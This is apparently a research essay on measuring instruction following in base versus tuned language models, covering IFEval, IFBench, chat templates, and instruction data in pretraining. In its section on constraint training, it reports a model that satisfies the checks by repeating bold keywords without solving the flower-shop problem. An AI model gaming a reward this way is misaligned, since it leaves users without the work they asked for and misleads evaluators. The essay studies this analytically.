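A base model's IFEval score can change greatly without a matching change in ability, as the Yi models show. On the leaderboard, the ordinary Yi-6B scored 28.9% on IFEval, while its long-context version, which can process much longer inputs, scored only 8.4%. Their MMLU-Pro accuracies were close, at 29.9% and 28.4%. At 34B, the ordinary model scored 30.5% on IFEval and the long-context version 15.4%.

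The 6B long-context model's score corresponds to passing 40 of 541 prompts and satisfying 79 constraints. Each passed prompt includes at least one constraint, so at most 39 of the satisfied constraints belong to the other 501 prompts. The model therefore satisfied no constraints on at least 462 prompts.

Ordinary English would surely have passed more often than that. The model may have written nothing, stopped after a few words or produced broken text on most prompts. Its low score probably reflects bad output in general rather than a special difficulty with constraints. A similar problem could have lowered the base Llama-3.1-8B's score, which was 8.9%.

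That model could apparently give relevant answers to some requests. In the tests by Samuel and colleagues, it scored 4.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for its tuned version. The gap was about 2 points for all three pairs. A judge can give partial credit for a relevant answer in the wrong form, while strict per-prompt scoring gives none.

### Chat templates

Developers usually tune chat models on text formatted with a chat template, and leaving out the template at test time can make the models perform worse, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024). A base model may never have seen the template's markers and might treat them as text to continue. Base models in tests by Hewitt and colleagues did this when they copied an angle bracket from the markers around the request.

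The Yi base models didn't have this problem, because the leaderboard used a template only for their tuned versions. Each model therefore had a suitable format, but the difference in format could explain part of the gap. Testing each model with and without the template would separate this from the effect of tuning.

The prompt format used for the three newer base models is less clear. Samuel and colleagues don't specify it in their main results. The study's published code, *ReDiPO* by vsamuel2003, has separate settings for base and tuned models, but its description doesn't specify whether the base setting adds a template. If it does, the unfamiliar format could partly explain the low base scores.

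A poorly matched format could also affect a tuned model. A Hindi version of Phi-4 on the leaderboard scored 0.8% on IFEval without a template, although it answered 52% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The leaderboard gives no reason for the low score, but a formatting problem seems more likely than such a capable model failing to satisfy even the easiest constraints.

### Constraints that models haven't practised

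Once IFEval became popular, developers could tune models on its own types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* describes synthetic training data as the most common way to improve IFEval scores, and notes that the developers of Nemotron-4, an Nvidia model, built such data from IFEval's list of constraints. Yi-34B-Chat appeared one week after the IFEval paper, so it probably wasn't trained on such data. Some of the rise in tuned models' scores since then may be specific to the test.

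IFBench tests how well models generalize to new constraints. It combines 58 new types of constraint with requests from real conversations that its developers had kept out of public data. People checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint, for example, requires two statements for every question, a ratio that ordinary text would rarely have by accident.

The developers also used reinforcement learning to train base and tuned models on IFEval's constraints and 29 other new types. A program checked each answer and rewarded the model for every constraint it satisfied. None of the 58 test constraints was in the training. The table gives scores before and after:

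| Starting model | IFEval before | IFBench before | IFEval after | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | – | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, tuned from Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 25.2 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | – | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 74.7 | 31.3 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | – | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 61.7 | 16.7 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

Before this training, the tuned models scored 43 to 56 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The developers attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so overfitting can't account for all of it.

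Their experiment with the numbers inside constraints gives cleaner evidence. One model was trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained on the same range as the test, so the models had learned something narrower than how to obey a limit.

The study gives no IFBench scores for untrained base models, so the zero-shot gap on IFBench is unknown. It can't exceed the tuned model's score, though, because a base model can't score below zero. The three tuned models here score between 17 and 31, so their gaps can be no larger than that, while the three newer pairs on IFEval have gaps of 47 to 65 points. At least for tuned models like these, IFEval probably overstates how much tuning helps models follow unfamiliar constraints.

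More recent tuned models do much better. Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, published scores in May 2026 that ranged from 54.3% to 82.9% for leading models. The ranking didn't match the models' general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broad index of ability but scored below 60% on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which ran the tests, told Ai2 that training for coding or tool use rarely improves how well models follow complex instructions. If so, a larger or generally better model may not obey constraints better unless its developers train it to.

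### Satisfying the constraint and missing the task

Base models can learn to satisfy constraints through reinforcement learning without first learning from example answers. After this training, the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored within 4 points of their tuned counterparts on IFEval and 8 to 10 points higher on IFBench. They were also allowed longer answers and given a template that encouraged reasoning, so their higher IFBench scores may not be due to starting from a base model.

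This kind of training can only reinforce answers that a model already produces at least occasionally, so the base models must have satisfied some constraints before training. Some of those successes may have been accidental.

Models could score high on constraints and still be poor assistants. The trained Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 15.3% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems and won 1.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The tuned Tülu model scored 83.2% and 21.3% after the same kind of training.

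In one printed example, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required several keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over without solving the problem.

The developers reduced this tendency by adding a reward for how well the answer addressed the prompt. With the extra reward, the Tülu model's AlpacaEval win rate was 31.6%, close to the 33.5% it had before constraint training. Its IFBench score was 30%, about 5 points higher than before that training but well below the 44.6% it reached with the constraint reward alone.

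## Instruction-like text in the training data of base models

GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT were trained mostly on ordinary text. Many developers now mix instructions and answers into the last part of pretraining and still call the result a base model. The name is defensible because the model is still trained only to predict the next token. But its zero-shot score, B, partly reflects training on the kind of data that Wei and colleagues used to turn LaMDA-PT into FLAN.

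### Tasks that already occur on the web

An influential hypothesis from 2019 holds that language models learn tasks implicitly. A model that trains on forum pages, for example, might pick up the structure of questions and answers. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* questions how implicit this learning is. Many websites are lists of trivia questions with answers, which amount to a labelled dataset for answering questions from memory. The paper hypothesizes that such explicit tasks play a large role in base models' zero-shot ability.

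They didn't test this by removing the trivia pages and retraining. If they are right, though, every base model trained on the web has had some instruction-like text in its training data, and newer ones differ from GPT-3 in how much there is and whether someone added it deliberately.

### Instruction data in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so the exact shares are known. It trained OLMo 2 first on about 4 to 6 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. A much shorter stage called midtraining followed, in which the learning rate fell to zero and the data came from a smaller, more selective collection. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes three midtraining mixes of different lengths, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one. The table gives shares of the tokens in each mix:

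| Type of text | OLMo 2, 50 billion | OLMo 2, 100 billion | OLMo 2, 300 billion | OLMo 3, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data, mostly FLAN | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions with answers | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Mathematics, mostly synthetic | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% | 19.2% |
| Written-out reasoning | – | – | – | 8.3% |

Even the smallest mix contains about 8.3 billion tokens of FLAN data, more than 30 times as many as Wei and colleagues used to tune FLAN. The collection has grown since then, and Ai2 removed items that overlapped with its tests. The 8.3 billion tokens are only about 0.2% of the tokens in one training run, but they come at the end, when earlier research cited in *Olmo 3* suggests that memorization is strongest.

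Ai2 added instruction and reasoning examples to the OLMo 3 base model's training data, partly to prepare the model for later tuning. About a sixth of the instruction data came from the collection used to tune Tülu 3. Some of the question data came from Reddit posts that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. In a small trial, replacing half of the web text with these questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8%.

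Instruction data also influenced which web pages OLMo 3 trained on in the first stage. Ai2 scored pages with a classifier trained on instruction data, chat logs and answers to questions on Reddit as examples of good text, then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. A page can therefore get extra weight for resembling an assistant's answer, and the instruction share doesn't reflect this.

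The format of the instructions mattered too. When Ai2 included a chat template's special tokens in the training data, the model wrote those tokens in its answers, so the marking program could no longer find the results and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 49% to 0%. Ai2 went back to separating the messages with blank lines. OLMo 3's base model was therefore trained on instructions in plain text but not in a chat template, which matters when choosing a format to test it with.

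### What other developers disclose

Public reports on language models rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data, according to *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes small models from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. The report's main results table includes 23 models from other developers, only six of which are marked as having a fully disclosed training corpus. The Llama 2, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models in the table are not among the six.

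Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) reviewed the technical reports of many base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They report that Qwen, MAP-Neo and a version of OLMo before OLMo 2 explicitly included instruction data in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering and similar tasks. The developers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their data mixtures by testing the effect on benchmarks, which could favour task-like text without anyone adding instructions. The paper doesn't give the share of instruction-like text in any of these models' training data.

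*OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how midtraining affects later reinforcement learning, describes adding instruction data at earlier stages of training as increasingly common. The study's own mixture contained 1% instruction data.

Qwen3-4B had the highest base score on IFEval among the models compared earlier, despite being the smallest. Instruction data could be the reason, but we can't confirm this without knowing what was in its pretraining data.

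### Adding instruction data to one training run

Li and colleagues continued training one checkpoint of a 1.9-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, each lasting 50,000 steps with a falling learning rate. One run used only natural text. The other was identical except that 7% of the data were instructions.

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 61.61 | 78.86 | 17.25 |
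| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 | 16.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 | 16.08 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 43.61 | 52.41 | 8.80 |
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | 7.46 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 | 6.09 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |

These effects are large for such a small change in the data. Some of the gain on ARC may come from learning to answer with a letter, because Li and colleagues scored those questions both by letter and by full text and kept the higher result. The loss on HellaSwag is consistent with FLAN's results, where tuning also didn't help models choose the ending of a passage.

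Bilibili also released two finished models, one trained with instruction data and one without. Here the HellaSwag score moved in the opposite direction, from 62.63 without instructions to 80.69 with them. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. My guess is that the finished model was trained on a different selection of instructions, in which case the effect depends on the content of the instructions as well as their share of the data.

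Ai2's experiments found smaller effects. For OLMo 2 at 7 billion parameters, the cleanest comparison is between two mixes that both contained mathematics, one of which also had about 7% instruction and question data. Adding this data raised the MMLU score by 0.8 points and did not change the average on a set of multiple-choice tests, which stayed at 75.7. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 52.0% to 46.5%, but the test had only 200 questions, so the drop could easily be noise.

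The effect on MMLU was much smaller than in Bilibili's experiment, although the share of instructions was about the same. One possible reason is that OLMo 2 7B could already handle lettered questions. It scored 59.8% on MMLU before midtraining, while the 1B version scored 26.9%, close to guessing. Midtraining then raised the 7B model's score by 3.9 points and the 1B model's by 17.4. Those gains come from the whole midtraining stage, so they don't isolate the effect of the instructions, but they suggest that a model benefits most when it hasn't yet learned the format.

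For OLMo 3, Ai2 removed the instructions and the written-out reasoning together from the training data and kept the total number of tokens the same. The average score on its base-model tests was 48.8 without them and 50.7 with them. Including them raised scores in every group of tests, by 5.6 points in mathematics and by 1.1 to 2.7 in the others. The reasoning data contained a lot of mathematics, so it may account for much of the gain in mathematics.

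None of these experiments measured how well the base model follows instructions. They used exam questions, mathematics, programming and similar tests, often with solved examples in the prompt. The base OLMo-3-7B, with about 6 billion tokens of instruction data in midtraining alone, did no better on IFEval than the Yi base models. This is somewhat surprising, because Hewitt and colleagues got some ordinary answers out of a base model by training it on a few hundred poems, which suggests that instruction data might have a larger effect on open-ended requests. Perhaps FLAN-style tasks, many of which have one short answer, give little practice with word limits and forbidden words. Bilibili has released both of its finished models, so running IFEval on the pair would be an easy way to learn more.

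### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues apply the term "training on the test task" to any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding instruction data or question templates. The term doesn't cover training on the test items themselves. The researchers don't regard the practice as cheating, but they are concerned that it distorts comparisons between models.

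They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those from before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices. They then fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of guessing. The constant c is the point on the log-compute scale at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

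The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. All 56 models were then tuned on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on each test, a drop of about 93% on MMLU and 97% on GSM8K, and was no longer statistically significant.

One might object that heavy tuning could hide a real difference by teaching the older models what the newer ones had learned properly. On multiple-choice tests, there is good evidence against this, because the lead also vanishes without any tuning when the format changes:

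| Test | Newer models' lead, full-text answers | Lead, lettered answers | Lead, lettered answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The MMLU lead of 6.8 comes from a separate fit. Newer models seem to have about as much knowledge as older ones trained with the same compute, but they are better at matching an answer to its letter. GSM8K has no equivalent check, and I find the objection harder to dismiss there. An older model could learn a fair amount of mathematics, as well as the format, from about 200 million tokens of worked mathematics.

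The same study found that task data changes the size at which an ability seems to appear. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at roughly the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia base model. After tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at roughly the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. An apparent minimum size for a task may therefore reflect the models' training data as much as their size.

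These results are all accuracy scores on tests with solved examples in the prompt, except for some of the tuned comparisons, which are specific to one task. They don't show how much of a newer base model's ability to follow an instruction without examples comes from instruction data.

### When size and data change together

Here is an invented example. Two sizes of model each come in two versions, one with instruction data in pretraining and one without, and the score after tuning depends only on size:

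| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 70 | 85 |
| Base, no instruction data | 20 | 35 |
| Base, with instruction data | 40 | 55 |
| Gap, no instruction data | 50 | 50 |
| Gap, with instruction data | 30 | 30 |

Size has no effect on the gap here. But if the only models available are the smaller one without instruction data and the larger one with it, the gap falls from 50 points to 30, and anyone who doesn't know about the data will conclude that larger models need tuning less. If instead the smaller model had the instruction data, the gap would seem to grow with size.

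Write G(size, data) for the gap. The observed change splits into two parts:

G(large, with) − G(small, without) = [G(large, with) − G(small, with)] + [G(small, with) − G(small, without)]

The first bracket is the effect of size, which is 0 in the example, and the second is the effect of the data, which is −20. Comparing only two models cannot separate the two effects.

This is a problem for the 2026 mathematics comparison by Munjal and colleagues, which includes models from several developers, so the larger models differ from the smaller ones in much more than size. Comparing only the Qwen3 models is better, provided all the sizes were trained on the same data.

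### Comparisons that separate size from data

OLMo 2 comes fairly close to a clean comparison, since it is one family at four sizes with published data and scores from before and after midtraining. These are the GSM8K scores, with the two gaps worked out from them:

| Size | Base, before midtraining | Base, after midtraining | Tuned | Gap from before | Gap from after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 43.8 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 24.5 |
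| 7B | 24.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 | 61.0 | 17.6 |
| 13B | 37.3 | 75.1 | 87.4 | 50.1 | 12.3 |
| 32B | 56.2 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

The base models had solved examples in their prompts, and Ai2 tested the tuned models with a different set of evaluations, so these aren't zero-shot gaps. They still show how much the gap depends on which checkpoint counts as the base model. Between 62% and 75% of the improvement from the first column to the tuned model came by the end of midtraining. After midtraining, the 7B model scores 11 points higher than the 32B model does before midtraining. GSM8K is an extreme case, because Ai2 designed much of the midtraining math data to improve this score.

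The gap shrinks with size from either starting point, so comparing different stages doesn't fully explain the trend in this family. But the data also differed somewhat between sizes. Ai2 used the 50-billion-token mix for the 1B and 7B models and the two longer mixes for the larger ones, so a midtraining run for the 13B or 32B model included at least twice as much FLAN data. The larger models were also pretrained on more text.

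The 1B and 7B models are the best matched pair, although they differ slightly because the 7B model is an average of three midtraining runs and the 1B model comes from one. From 1B to 7B, the gap after midtraining fell from 24.5 to 17.6 points, while the share of the base model's errors that tuning removed rose from 44% to 54%.

Comparing successive checkpoints of a single run is useful for studying the effect of data because model size stays constant, but the learning rate can change along with the data. When Ai2 midtrained the 7B model on more of its ordinary pretraining mix, its average on multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0 without any new kind of data. In a before-and-after comparison of a run that did add new data, a gain like this would be mistaken for an effect of that data. Bilibili's design avoids this problem because both runs start from the same checkpoint and follow the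 same learning-rate schedule.

Properly separating the effect of model size from that of training data would require repeating Bilibili's experiment at two or more sizes, tuning every resulting model in the same way, and testing them all on plain instructions. The results would provide real numbers for every cell of the invented table.
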